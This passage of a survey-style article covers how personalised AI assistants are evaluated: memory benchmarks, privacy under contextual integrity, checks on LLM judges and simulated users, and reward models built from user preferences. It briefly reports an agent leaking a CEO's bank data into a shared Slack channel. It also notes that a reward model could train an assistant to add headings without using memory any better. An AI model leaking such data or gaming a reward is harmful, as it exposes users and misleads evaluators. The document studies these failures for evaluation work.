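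On questions asked after a preference had changed or expired, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7 with the written summary, 73.1 with the full history and 56.9 with Mem0, a product that retrieves individual memories. This may be because an updated summary can replace the old preference, while a search may return an old statement without the later correction. Gemini's score rose less with a summary, from 63.7 to 67.4.

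*HorizonBench*, by Li and colleagues (2026), also tracks preferences that change over long histories. Liu and colleagues rate it as covering whether information is still current, but only partly covering the use of outdated preferences. To explain why an assistant failed, an evaluator has to know whether it followed the old preference or ignored both the old and the new one. Either error gives a wrong answer to a question about Maya's diet, but only following the old preference shows that the assistant remembered something.

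### Who may receive the information

An assistant can share a current, relevant fact with the wrong person. Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) offers a way to judge such cases. In this view, each setting, such as a hospital, a workplace or a friendship, has its own norms about which facts are appropriate there and how they may be passed on, so information isn't simply public or private. Sharing a fact respects privacy if it follows the norms of both the setting the fact came from and the one it enters.

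Maya's hospital appointment shows why one label per fact isn't enough.

| Recipient | Purpose | What the agent may reasonably share |
|---|---|---|
| The client | arranging lunch | that noon suits Maya |
| A taxi company | getting her to the hospital | the address and the pick-up time |
| The hospital | confirming the appointment | the appointment and any medical details it needs |
| A friend she has asked to collect her | getting her home | the address and the finishing time |

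Labelling the appointment private would prevent the agent from booking the taxi, and labelling it shareable would allow the agent to tell the client about it. Under the norms, Maya's wishes also matter. If she had asked the agent to explain to the client why lunch had to be early, mentioning the appointment would be appropriate.

*CIMemories*, by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), applies contextual integrity to models with lasting memory. It tests whether they adjust what they reveal from memory to suit the task, since a detail that one task requires can be inappropriate in another. Liu and colleagues don't count under-personalisation among the things *CIMemories* primarily measures, which matters because an assistant can avoid every leak by revealing nothing.

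A simple remedy is to report two numbers. If $R$ is the set of facts a message needs, $F$ the set it must not contain and $D$ the set it discloses, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|R\cap D|}{|R|},\qquad \text{leakage}=\frac{|F\cap D|}{|F|}.$$

Maya's invitation must include the place and the time and must not mention the appointment. The assistant's version includes both required details, for a coverage of 2/2, but also mentions the appointment, for a leakage of 1/1. An empty message would have a coverage of 0/2 and a leakage of 0/1. Combining the two scores into one would hide that the assistant's version is harmful while the empty message is merely useless.

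In October 2026, an agent exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in a company's Slack chat. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, reports that the leak happened after several agents had shared one cloud computer. The same balances would have been harmless in a private message to Mac.

If the shared computer was the cause, better judgement about what to write might not have been enough, because agents could access information intended for other agents. A test that gives one agent one user's data and grades only its final reply would miss this kind of failure. To catch it, evaluators would have to run several agents together, put private facts in some of their accounts, and check every message, file and post for those facts and for who could read it.

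## Checking whether the automatic judge can be trusted

Language models did most of the grading described in the last three sections. If one of these judges marks bookings for the wrong party size as correct, an agent's score rises without the agent getting better, so evaluators have to test the judge too. Usually, they have people grade a sample of the same attempts without seeing the judge's marks, then measure how often the people and the judge agree.

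### Agreement beyond chance

A simple percentage can flatter a judge. If an agent really met 80 of 100 criteria, a judge that passes everything without looking will agree with a careful person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ the share to expect if both graders handed out their passes and fails at random, each at their own usual rate. Then

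$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If a person and a judge grade the same 100 criteria, a kappa of 1 means they agree on all of them, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 criteria, so observed agreement is $p_o=0.90$. Each passes 80%, so chance agreement is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, and kappa is $(0.90-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.22/0.32$, or about 0.69. For the judge that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is 0.

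Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. Suppose a person finds four privacy leaks in 100 messages and the judge also flags four messages, but only two are the same. They agree on 96% of the messages, yet the judge missed half the leaks. Kappa is about 0.48, which reflects the problem better than the 96% does.

### Good results on two phone benchmarks

Ning and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge for iPrefBench, the benchmark with the fictional user Jordan. To check the judge, they sampled 100 attempts and had two people grade 50 each. They also had a second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, regrade every attempt in their main results.

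| What the judge decides | Agreement with people | Kappa | Agreement with second judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent met each criterion | 95.7% | 0.89 | 95.9% | 0.91 |
| Whether the whole task succeeded | 97.0% | 0.94 | 96.4% | 0.92 |
| Which ask-only details the agent asked about | 95.2% | 0.90 | 99.1% | 0.98 |
| How many unnecessary requests it made | 93.9% | 0.82 | 98.6% | 0.90 |

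Agreement is strong for both single criteria and whole tasks. It is slightly higher for whole tasks, probably because a disagreement over one criterion doesn't change the overall result if the agent has clearly failed another.

Even so, small differences between agents may not be reliable. With three disagreements in 100 attempts, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%. At a 3% error rate, the judge would give about four wrong verdicts on 130 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are only four tasks apart. If the errors favoured one of them, the ranking could be wrong.

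The check has two other weaknesses. First, only one person graded each attempt, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Second, Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the agents under test. Liu and colleagues list a preference for a model's own output as a known bias of LLM judges. The second judge makes serious favouritism less likely, but a breakdown of the disagreements by agent would be stronger evidence.

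The evidence for KnowU-Bench is more limited. Chen and colleagues compared the automatic scores for 26 attempts with the average rating from four experts. Combining rules with an LLM judge gave a lower mean absolute error (the average distance between the automatic score and the experts' rating) than using rules alone.

This supports adding a judge, but rules alone are a weak baseline because they can't assess qualities such as tone. The 26 attempts compared are also too few to show which kinds of criteria the judge gets wrong.

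### A harder test of the judge

Liu and colleagues built PersEvalBench, a set of 403 pairs of good and faulty replies, to test the judge rather than the assistant. The judge reads the full conversation and one reply, then labels the reply "right", "under" or "over".

The recognition rate is the share of faulty replies that receive the correct verdict. For misapplied information, such as an outdated preference, either error verdict counts as correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that the judge calls faulty.

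Liu and colleagues tested five judges but, because of release restrictions, published individual results for only four. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, appears only in some of the averages, so the best judge with published results may not be the best one tested. These are the results for all 403 scenarios, in percentages.

| Judge | Under-personalisation | Over-personalisation | Misapplied information | All errors | False alarms |
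|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.3 | 79.5 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 24.6 |
| GLM-5 | 54.6 | 75.5 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.5 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.2 | 41.7 | 33.6 | 32.0 | 2.5 |
| Always answers "over" | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 |

The last row shows the score for labelling every reply "over" without reading it. Its recognition rate is higher than that of all four judges, because "over" is the correct label for 273 of the 403 faulty replies (67.7%). But the label is wrong for every good reply, so a recognition rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

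False alarms become more of a problem when errors are rare. Half the replies in this benchmark are faulty, but a decent assistant would probably make fewer errors. Suppose 100 replies in 1,000 contain an error and the judges keep the same rates. Kimi K2.5 would correctly identify about 67 of the errors, but it would also flag about 221 of the 900 good replies. A developer would have to read more than three false alarms for each error it identified. GLM-5 would identify almost the same number of errors, with fewer than two false alarms for each.

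### How people did on the same replies

Two graduate students graded both replies in 100 of the scenarios, using the same information the judges had. They agreed with each other on 83.5% of the 200 replies (kappa = 0.72).

| Measure | People, average | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-personalisation recognised | 94.4 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Over-personalisation recognised | 56.3 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
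| Misapplied information recognised | 81.3 | 70.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 29.2 |
| All errors recognised | 76.0 | 68.0 | 58.0 | 55.0 | 29.0 |
| False alarms | 5.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

People were far better than Kimi, the best published judge, at noticing when a reply left out something that mattered. Each person recognised 34 of the 36 cases of this under-personalisation, while Kimi recognised 23. Their advantage in spotting misapplied information is less certain, because they graded those replies in a separate round and could have guessed what kind of error to look for.

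On over-personalisation the order reverses, with Kimi recognising 70.0% of the errors and people only 56.3%. One person recognised 25 of the 40 errors and the other 20. Kimi also calls many more good replies faulty, so part of its lead may come from flagging more replies overall. But people also seem to accept some unnecessary personal remarks that the benchmark counts as errors. For example, a reply that compares a restaurant to the user's taste in concerts is an error by the benchmark's definition, but some readers would find it friendly.

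The test's results therefore depend partly on the benchmark's own labels, which Liu and colleagues checked. A different pair of annotators found the intended error in 88 of 100 sampled faulty replies, and the researchers corrected the other 12. When a judge disagreed with the benchmark, both annotators agreed with the benchmark's label in 72.8% of cases and both rejected it in 7.8%. Bad labels probably explain few of the judges' apparent mistakes on this sample.

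The other 303 scenarios didn't all go through the same check. If 12% of their faulty replies also lacked the intended error, the full set would contain about 36 such replies. The comparison on the shared 100 scenarios is therefore more reliable, although the results are similar on both sets.

### Right to object, wrong about why

Across all five judges, 26.6% of verdicts on under-personalised replies were "over", so the judges often flagged a fault but got its direction wrong. A developer who followed such a verdict would make the assistant use less personal information when it should use more.

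Some of these replies might contain a second, accidental error that does deserve "over". Liu and colleagues had both annotators look for such cases. The rate was still 21.1% after every reply that either annotator flagged was removed. Liu and colleagues also read the explanations behind all 173 reversed verdicts. Every explanation cited something the user had really said but was wrong about whether it applied or how much it should count.

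Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation to help the judge find the evidence raised recognition by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points for the four published judges. Showing the judge only those parts was worse, because false alarms rose to 24.0%, compared with 12.5% for the highlighted full history. Without the surrounding conversation, the judge often mistook a correct detail for one the assistant had invented or borrowed from another task.

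The judges rely on the turns in the history that state the user's preference. In a test on 50 scenarios, removing those turns raised false alarms from 12.4% to 67.6%, while removing the same number of unrelated turns barely changed them. Locating this evidence is easier for the judges than applying it. They did worse at deciding how strongly a preference should count than at recognising that it belonged to another person or had expired.

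Changing the instructions didn't solve this either. Asking the judge to list the evidence before its verdict raised both recognition and false alarms. Making it fill in a table of the user's preferences first lowered recognition and, in most cases, false alarms. Each format changed how often the judge objected without improving its judgement.

### One reply at a time or two together

Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways of using a judge. In the first, the judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on its own, and the good reply scored higher than its faulty partner in 63.0% of pairs. In the second, the judge saw both replies together and chose the one that used the history better. It was right 89.0% of the time, and it picked the same reply in 90.5% of pairs when the order of the two replies changed.

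Ties make the gap look larger than it is. The separate scores were equal in 35.9% of pairs, and if a coin toss had settled those, separate scoring would have identified the good reply about 81% of the time. A five-point scale is coarse, and much of the benefit of seeing two replies together may come from forcing the judge to choose.

Comparing replies is still a sensible way to find out which of two assistants is better, but it can't show whether either reply is good enough, because the judge has to choose one even if both leak the user's hospital appointment. It also doesn't show whether the losing reply used too much personal information or too little.

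### Why one judge looks reliable and another does not

One judge matches human judgements on 95.7% of criteria, while others miss a third or more of the errors. These results seem to conflict, probably because the two benchmarks test different things, but no study has compared them directly.

The iPrefBench judge is given Jordan's profile and the hidden note, which show that Jordan wanted a table for four at half past seven, so it only has to check what the agent booked. A PersEvalBench judge is given no such answer and has to work out from a long conversation which facts about the user still apply and how much each should count before it can assess the reply. Highlighting the evidence helps the judge find the relevant passages, but it still has to interpret and weigh them, which may be why highlighting helped so little.

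Other differences could contribute. The judges were different models, one benchmark uses screenshots and the other text, and iPrefBench measures agreement with people while PersEvalBench measures agreement with labels its designers chose. Evaluators could easily test the explanation directly. If it is right, telling the PersEvalBench judges the intended role of each fact should raise their accuracy a lot, and giving the iPrefBench judge only the activity history, without the profile or the hidden note, should lower its accuracy.

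An older study, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), tested judges that had too little information. It gave models a persona, a short description of a real person with facts such as education and religion, and asked them to predict which of two answers that person would prefer. It then compared the prediction with the person's own choice.

GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. That average includes an easy set, where one of the two answers openly reflected the persona and GPT-4 scored 94.6%. On questions from opinion surveys it scored 63.5%. On 300 of those survey questions, the majority vote of three other people given the same personas was right 63.3% of the time, about the same as GPT-4's 62.3%.

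Dong and colleagues conclude that the personas often lack the information needed to judge a preference. For example, it is hard to infer what someone likes to drink from the fact that they are a doctor. As a partial remedy, they had the model rate its own certainty. GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100 on only about 16% of the survey questions, and it was right on 80.4% of those. The models are now old, but better ones can't infer a preference from a persona that lacks the relevant information.

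Comparing automatic judges with people helps to explain why a judge fails. If people fail too, as they did with the survey questions, the information is probably insufficient. If people succeed, as they did with under-personalisation, the information is sufficient and the judge is misreading it.

### Checking explicit criteria in long records

A judge that has the right answer can still make mistakes, because it has to find out what the agent did. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,458 items from research reports and records of coding agents. Each item pairs one piece of work with one criterion, and the judge decides whether the work meets it. Two groups of people labelled every item independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

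The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on items that meet the criterion and its accuracy on items that don't:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{all true passes}}+\frac{\text{correct fails}}{\text{all true fails}}\right).$$

A judge that passes everything scores 50%, however common passes are. The best judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 on coding records, at 89.4%. They did about as well as a careful person: before the researchers settled their differences, the human labels averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records when scored against the final labels. Weaker models were much worse on the coding records, which average 49,400 tokens and include failed attempts and repairs.

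The errors were mainly of two kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion. In one example, condensed from a real case, an agent has a rule against revealing passwords and similar data, and must keep the rule secret from the user. When the user asks for a secret key, the agent refuses but explains that a strict rule forbids it. The criterion is whether the agent kept its hidden instructions out of the conversation, and the judge passes the agent because it didn't reveal the key.

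Other errors came from judges that added their own requirements. For Jordan's booking, this would mean failing a correct reservation because the agent hadn't explained why it chose the restaurant.

Strong judges mostly made different mistakes. For three of the best models, the average overlap between their errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. A second judge is therefore a good way to find doubtful verdicts. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding but lenient about research, so the choice of judge can favour a careful agent or a careless one.

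Peng and colleagues also tested two common ways of running a judge. Asking about several criteria at once saves money, but on coding records every model tested became less accurate with four or five criteria per request, often by ten points or more. Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote helped, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, though further votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

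iPrefBench gives its judge all of a task's criteria in one request, with an average of five per task. The judge's high agreement with people suggests that grading the criteria together did little harm in this benchmark. But its phone tasks take about 20 steps, which makes them shorter than most coding records. For longer tasks, evaluators should check whether the marks change when the judge handles one criterion at a time.

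Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the available evidence. That was reasonable for a test with fixed answers, but "the message sounds like Lucas" is the kind of criterion they would have removed. Their results therefore support using a judge to check the party size, but are little evidence that one can assess tone.

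### The simulated user needs checking too

Even with a reliable judge, a test is flawed if the simulated user gives the agent bad information. Ning and colleagues read all 89 answers that their simulator gave to four of the agents and found 86 of them sound. In two of the other three, the agent asked an unnecessary question and the simulator gave an answer that Jordan's data didn't support. In the third, the agent asked for the date, party size and restaurant, and the simulator also gave the time.

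This shows that the simulator follows its instructions, but not that it behaves like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

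The simulators were more cooperative than people and gave more information at the start. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt telling the simulator to behave more like a person made some of its habits more human but made it less like a person overall.

The same study compared people's ratings of the conversations with GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and how willing the customer would be to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether it had completed the task. The benchmark's code-based check was not a safe substitute, because people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures. Known errors in the benchmark's tasks may explain some of that difference.

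Jordan's simulator has a different bias. Ning and colleagues instruct it to answer only what the agent asks, and it nearly always does. A real person asked "What time?" might well answer "Half past seven, and there'll be four of us". But people also leave out things that a simulator would mention, so it's hard to say whether Jordan is easier or harder to deal with than a real user.

The choice of simulator can also change the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's success rate differed by almost nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. The effect is probably smaller in iPrefBench, where agents rarely ask the user anything, but it could grow as agents learn to ask more.

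Researchers have developed scores for how realistic a user simulator is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested these scores in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They ran the same session twice with the same agent, once with the normal simulator and once with one that had a planted fault, such as approving broken work or forgetting the user's requirements. A useful score should be lower for the faulty version.

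Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether four existing sets of scores could detect ten faults. Two sets detected six of the faults, one detected five, and the set by Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. All four missed a simulated user who favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' new set of scores detected all ten, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they also chose the faults. Their method is more valuable than the result, and it works equally well for testing a judge.

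### A practical checking procedure

An evaluator who wants to use a judge for a test like Jordan's could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the correct values before any agent runs, and give them to the judge. Keep a separate list of criteria for which nobody can write a value in advance, such as whether a personal remark was appropriate. A good result on the first list says nothing about the second.

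2. Have two people grade the same sample independently, with the same information as the judge. Include every type of criterion and plenty of failures. If the two people often disagree, rewrite the criterion before blaming the judge.

3. Report agreement and kappa, and also how many errors the judge missed and how many good results it failed. Do this separately for each type of criterion, because a judge that is excellent on party sizes can hide one that is poor on privacy.

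4. Plant faults. Take a successful attempt, change the booking from four people to two, and see whether the judge notices. Then try the wrong restaurant, an outdated preference and a leaked appointment, and include some unchanged attempts to catch false alarms. Even if the judge catches all of 30 planted faults, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones.

5. Regrade everything with a judge from another company, and have people read the cases where the two differ. They should also read a random selection of the cases where the judges agree, since both may make the same mistake.

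6. Use one criterion per request for long records, at least on the sample, and take three votes where the verdict changes from run to run.

7. Read the simulated user's answers and check them against the profile and the hidden note. Then repeat some tasks with a different model as the user, and a smaller set with people in that role. If the agents change places, the ranking depends on the simulator.

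8. Compare the gap between two agents with the judge's error rate. If four tasks separate them and the judge gets about four wrong, have people grade the tasks on which the agents' results differ before declaring a winner.

The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the judge model, its instructions or the type of task changes. Even an unchanged judge can become less reliable as the agents improve, because the obvious failures disappear, leaving the cases that are harder to judge.

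## Comparing test scores with what real users prefer

Even if a judge passes all of these checks, evaluators have only compared it with other outsiders, not with the user. Jordan's usual restaurant counts as the right answer because reviewers decided that it was. Jordan is fictional, so no real user can say whether the booking was a good one.

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives an example in which Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course that they love golf, when they only go there for their son. An annotator with the same photos would probably make the same mistake. The judge and the annotator would then agree that a golf holiday was a good suggestion, and only the user could correct them.

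### Agreement with outsiders and agreement with the user

Suppose a judge gives the same pass-or-fail verdict as outside annotators in 95% of cases, and the annotators agree with the user in 70%. The judge departs from the annotators in five cases out of 100, and each departure moves it either towards the user or away. It must therefore agree with the user in 65% to 75% of cases. In general, if $a$ is the judge's agreement with the annotators and $b$ is the annotators' agreement with the user, the judge's agreement with the user, $c$, satisfies

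$$a+b-1\;\le\; c\;\le\; 1-|a-b|.$$

A judge that matched the annotators perfectly would still agree with this user only 70% of the time.

For a party size, $b$ should be close to 100%, because once the user has said "four", anyone can check that the booking is for four people. It could be much lower for judging whether a personal remark is welcome. Nobody can measure $b$ in a test with an invented user.

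*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used 550 real conversations from 50 people, but relied on outside annotators rather than the users themselves. The conversations came from existing collections, mainly WildChat, a large set of chats with language models. Models often inferred too much from these chats, for example concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". The annotators judged about 20% of the facts extracted about users to be relevant to a new question, while the models marked 40% to 60% as relevant.

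Even when the models received only the facts that annotators had marked as relevant, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than a generic one. LLM judges gave higher ratings, and the best judge's ratings correlated at only about 0.37 with the annotators'. But the annotators didn't know the users either, and Zhang and colleagues say that, ideally, users should judge the replies themselves.

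People can also prefer replies personalised for someone else. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants chose the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons without knowing the invented users or their preferences. They couldn't have been judging whether the reply suited the user, so they may have found it more sensible in general.

### People judging replies based on their own memories

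For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities asked users directly. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a profile, a list of preferences and a set of recent questions. The prompt included an instruction to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details. Participants could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month.

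For each question, the researchers retrieved nine memories and randomly picked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5. The chosen model answered twice, once with the memories and once without. Its instructions for using the memories came in three versions:

- Conservative instructions allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer.
- Ordinary instructions asked for memories where they were relevant and appropriate.
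- Aggressive instructions encouraged the model to use personal details whenever possible.

A language model then selected 15 pairs per person in which the memories had made a substantial difference. Participants saw the two replies side by side, with no label showing which one used memory, and said which they would prefer to receive. After quality checks, 821 judgements from 87 people remained.

| | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
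|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary instructions | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary instructions | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

The small differences under conservative and ordinary instructions could easily be chance, but the 15-point gap under aggressive instructions is harder to dismiss as chance. People tended to prefer GPT's and Claude's replies with memory but Gemini's without it, so whether memory helps or harms seems to depend on how a model uses it. Since the selection favoured pairs in which memory changed the reply a lot, the figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use.

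One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The reply with memory suggested starting at noon, because the user is most productive then. The reply without memory suggested late morning or early afternoon and added a final run-through and a check the next morning. The participant found the reply without memory "much better".

An outside grader would probably have passed the noon suggestion because it used a true and relevant fact. The participant gave no reason, but may have cared more about the extra detail than about personalisation.

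### Learning to predict the choices

The researchers then built a reward model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. They used only the 291 pairs in which someone had called one reply "much better".

First, a language model looked at ten pairs with the participants' choices and proposed ten criteria that might explain those choices. After five such rounds, another pass merged the duplicates. In one run this left 12 criteria, three about the use of memory and nine about features such as length, headings and whether the reply gave a clear next step.

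Next, the researchers scored every pair on each criterion and fitted a weight to each score. If $\mathbf{x}$ holds a pair's scores, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights and $b$ a constant, the predicted probability that the person prefers the reply with memory is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})}}.$$

They tested the model only on people whose choices it had not seen during training.

| Predictor | Correct predictions |
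|---|---|
| Always choose the reply without memory | 55.0% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model, given the memories | 52.9% |
| Skywork without the memories | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with the written criteria | 59.6% |
| Learned weights, memory criteria only | 62.5% |
| Learned weights, other criteria only | 67.0% |
| Learned weights, all criteria | 72.8% |

The existing evaluators chose personalised replies more often than participants did. Participants chose the reply with memory in 45.0% of these pairs, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2% and Skywork, when given the memories, chose it in 81.1%. Giving GPT-5.2 the criteria barely helped, so the improvement came mostly from learning how much each criterion mattered to people.

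However, 55% is a weak baseline because preferences differed so much between the models that wrote the replies. The published percentages imply that always choosing memory for GPT and Claude and no memory for Gemini would have been right in 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64%. That rule relies on hindsight, but it suggests that the learned model's real advantage is closer to nine points than to 18. Most of the gain came from GPT's replies, where the learned model was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.8% for always choosing the more popular side.

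Headings and length had the two largest weights. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in headings nearly doubled the predicted odds that someone would prefer the reply with memory. The same increase in the relevance of the memories raised those odds by about half. These are correlations, and longer replies may also have been more thorough. But an assistant trained on this score could learn to add headings rather than use memory better.

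The model was more reliable when it was confident. On the quarter of pairs where its prediction was furthest from 50%, it was right 88.8% of the time. An evaluator could use it for those pairs and ask people about the rest.

### When users disagree with themselves

Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same reply as before in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

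The researchers describe their model's 72.8% as approaching the 73.9%, which might suggest that there is little left to gain. But a predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. Suppose someone picks the reply they usually favour with probability $m$, independently each time. Two of their choices then match with probability

$$m^2+(1-m)^2.$$

If this equals 0.739, $m$ is about 0.85, so a predictor that always named the favoured reply would be right about 85% of the time. If people instead had firm opinions on some pairs and chose at random on the others, the limit on accuracy would be 74%. The real limit is probably between the two, but 46 comparisons are too few to estimate it precisely.

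A user's judgements may change by mistake or because the user wants something different, such as a short answer on a busy day and a long one at the weekend. Either way, a single judgement from each user is a noisy measure of what that user prefers.

### Better recall and better replies

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether remembering more about a user leads to replies that suit them better. A model extracted facts and preferences from 2,500 long WildChat dialogues, and annotators checked what it extracted. The researchers then compared GPT-4.1-mini on its own with memory systems built around the same model.

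| System | Facts about the user recalled | Follows preferences | Separates real facts from role-play | Emotional fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 35.8% | 50.1% | 26.0% | 2.79 |
| EverMemOS | 93.4% | 78.9% | 16.7% | 2.68 |
| A-Mem | 88.3% | 54.2% | 22.4% | 1.98 |
| MemOS | 82.4% | 49.4% | 14.4% | 2.05 |
| LightMem | 81.2% | 44.1% | 15.8% | 1.79 |
| Mem0g | 72.3% | 40.9% | 19.6% | 1.87 |
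| Mem0 | 69.2% | 41.2% | 16.4% | 1.88 |

All six systems recalled far more than the model alone, but only two followed preferences better. The systems that recalled more tended to follow preferences better, so recall seems to matter but isn't enough on its own. Every system also did worse at emotional fit and at ignoring facts from role-play. For instance, an assistant might put a student's details in a middle-aged professional's CV because the user once pretended to be a student.

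One reason may be that the systems store too much. Only 5% of what EverMemOS extracted matched the verified facts. GPT-4.1-mini's emotional fit score rose from 2.79 to 3.21 when it received the correct memories directly. The harm may therefore come less from memory itself than from irrelevant or mistaken entries.

AlpsBench uses dialogues from real users, but those users did not grade the replies. GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the grading. Xiao and colleagues report that its grades matched those of human experts on 83% of these items, but the experts were not the users who wrote the dialogues.

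### Living with a personalised assistant

Choosing between two replies differs from using one assistant for a week. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had their answers to a long survey, one that had access to their earlier sessions, or one that had no information about them.

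People rated both personalised chatbots as more tailored to them, by 0.79 standard deviations for the survey version and 0.67 for the memory version, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days in all three groups, so in a study that tested only a personalised chatbot, the effect of familiarity might have looked like an effect of personalisation.

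On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know the user too soon, but that can't explain the result for the memory version, which had nothing to remember yet. They also note that the personalised versions had different instructions, which seems the more likely cause.

The participants never saw what another chatbot would have said, so they may have missed improvements that a side-by-side comparison would reveal. But they did experience effects that build up over several days, which a single comparison can't measure.

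Some smaller studies also use people's own accounts or writing. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to build a personal website, rated their satisfaction after each step and then looked through what ChatGPT had stored about them. In *I, Robot?* (2025), the lead author spent three months using a communication app personalised to him. The app logged how many of its suggestions he accepted, and he recorded in a diary whether any felt too personal. Recording both is useful because someone may accept a suggestion to save time and still dislike it.

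Few, if any, published studies seem to have people grade a phone agent working in their own apps. In *PriMobiBench* (2026), 16 people looked at screenshots of a phone agent at work and rated the privacy risks, but the user was invented and the participants supplied no data of their own. *ScaleWoB* (2026) asked volunteers what they would like a phone agent to do, such as reminding students in a group chat who hadn't handed in their homework. It turned these requests into artificial tasks without collecting private messages or payment records.

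The evidence that users don't reliably prefer personalised replies comes from chat. It may not apply to agents, because a user who is indifferent to a personal remark would still object if an agent booked the wrong restaurant.

### Real and simulated users on the same tasks

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, say that few studies directly compare simulated users with real ones. The largest such comparison covered here is the customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues from the previous section. They combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble people, such as conversational style and ratings of the agent, into a score out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

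The benchmark's code failed many conversations that people considered successful, but it also made errors in the other direction. People considered 33% of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes.

But these people were playing customers with assigned goals, so they could say whether the agent had met those goals but not whether it had understood them personally. A comparison for personalised tasks would need volunteers to use several agents with their own data, and a simulator given each volunteer's profile to attempt the same tasks with the same agents. The evaluator could then check whether the agents ranked in the same order with the volunteers as with the simulator. No published study seems to have done this.

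### What companies publish

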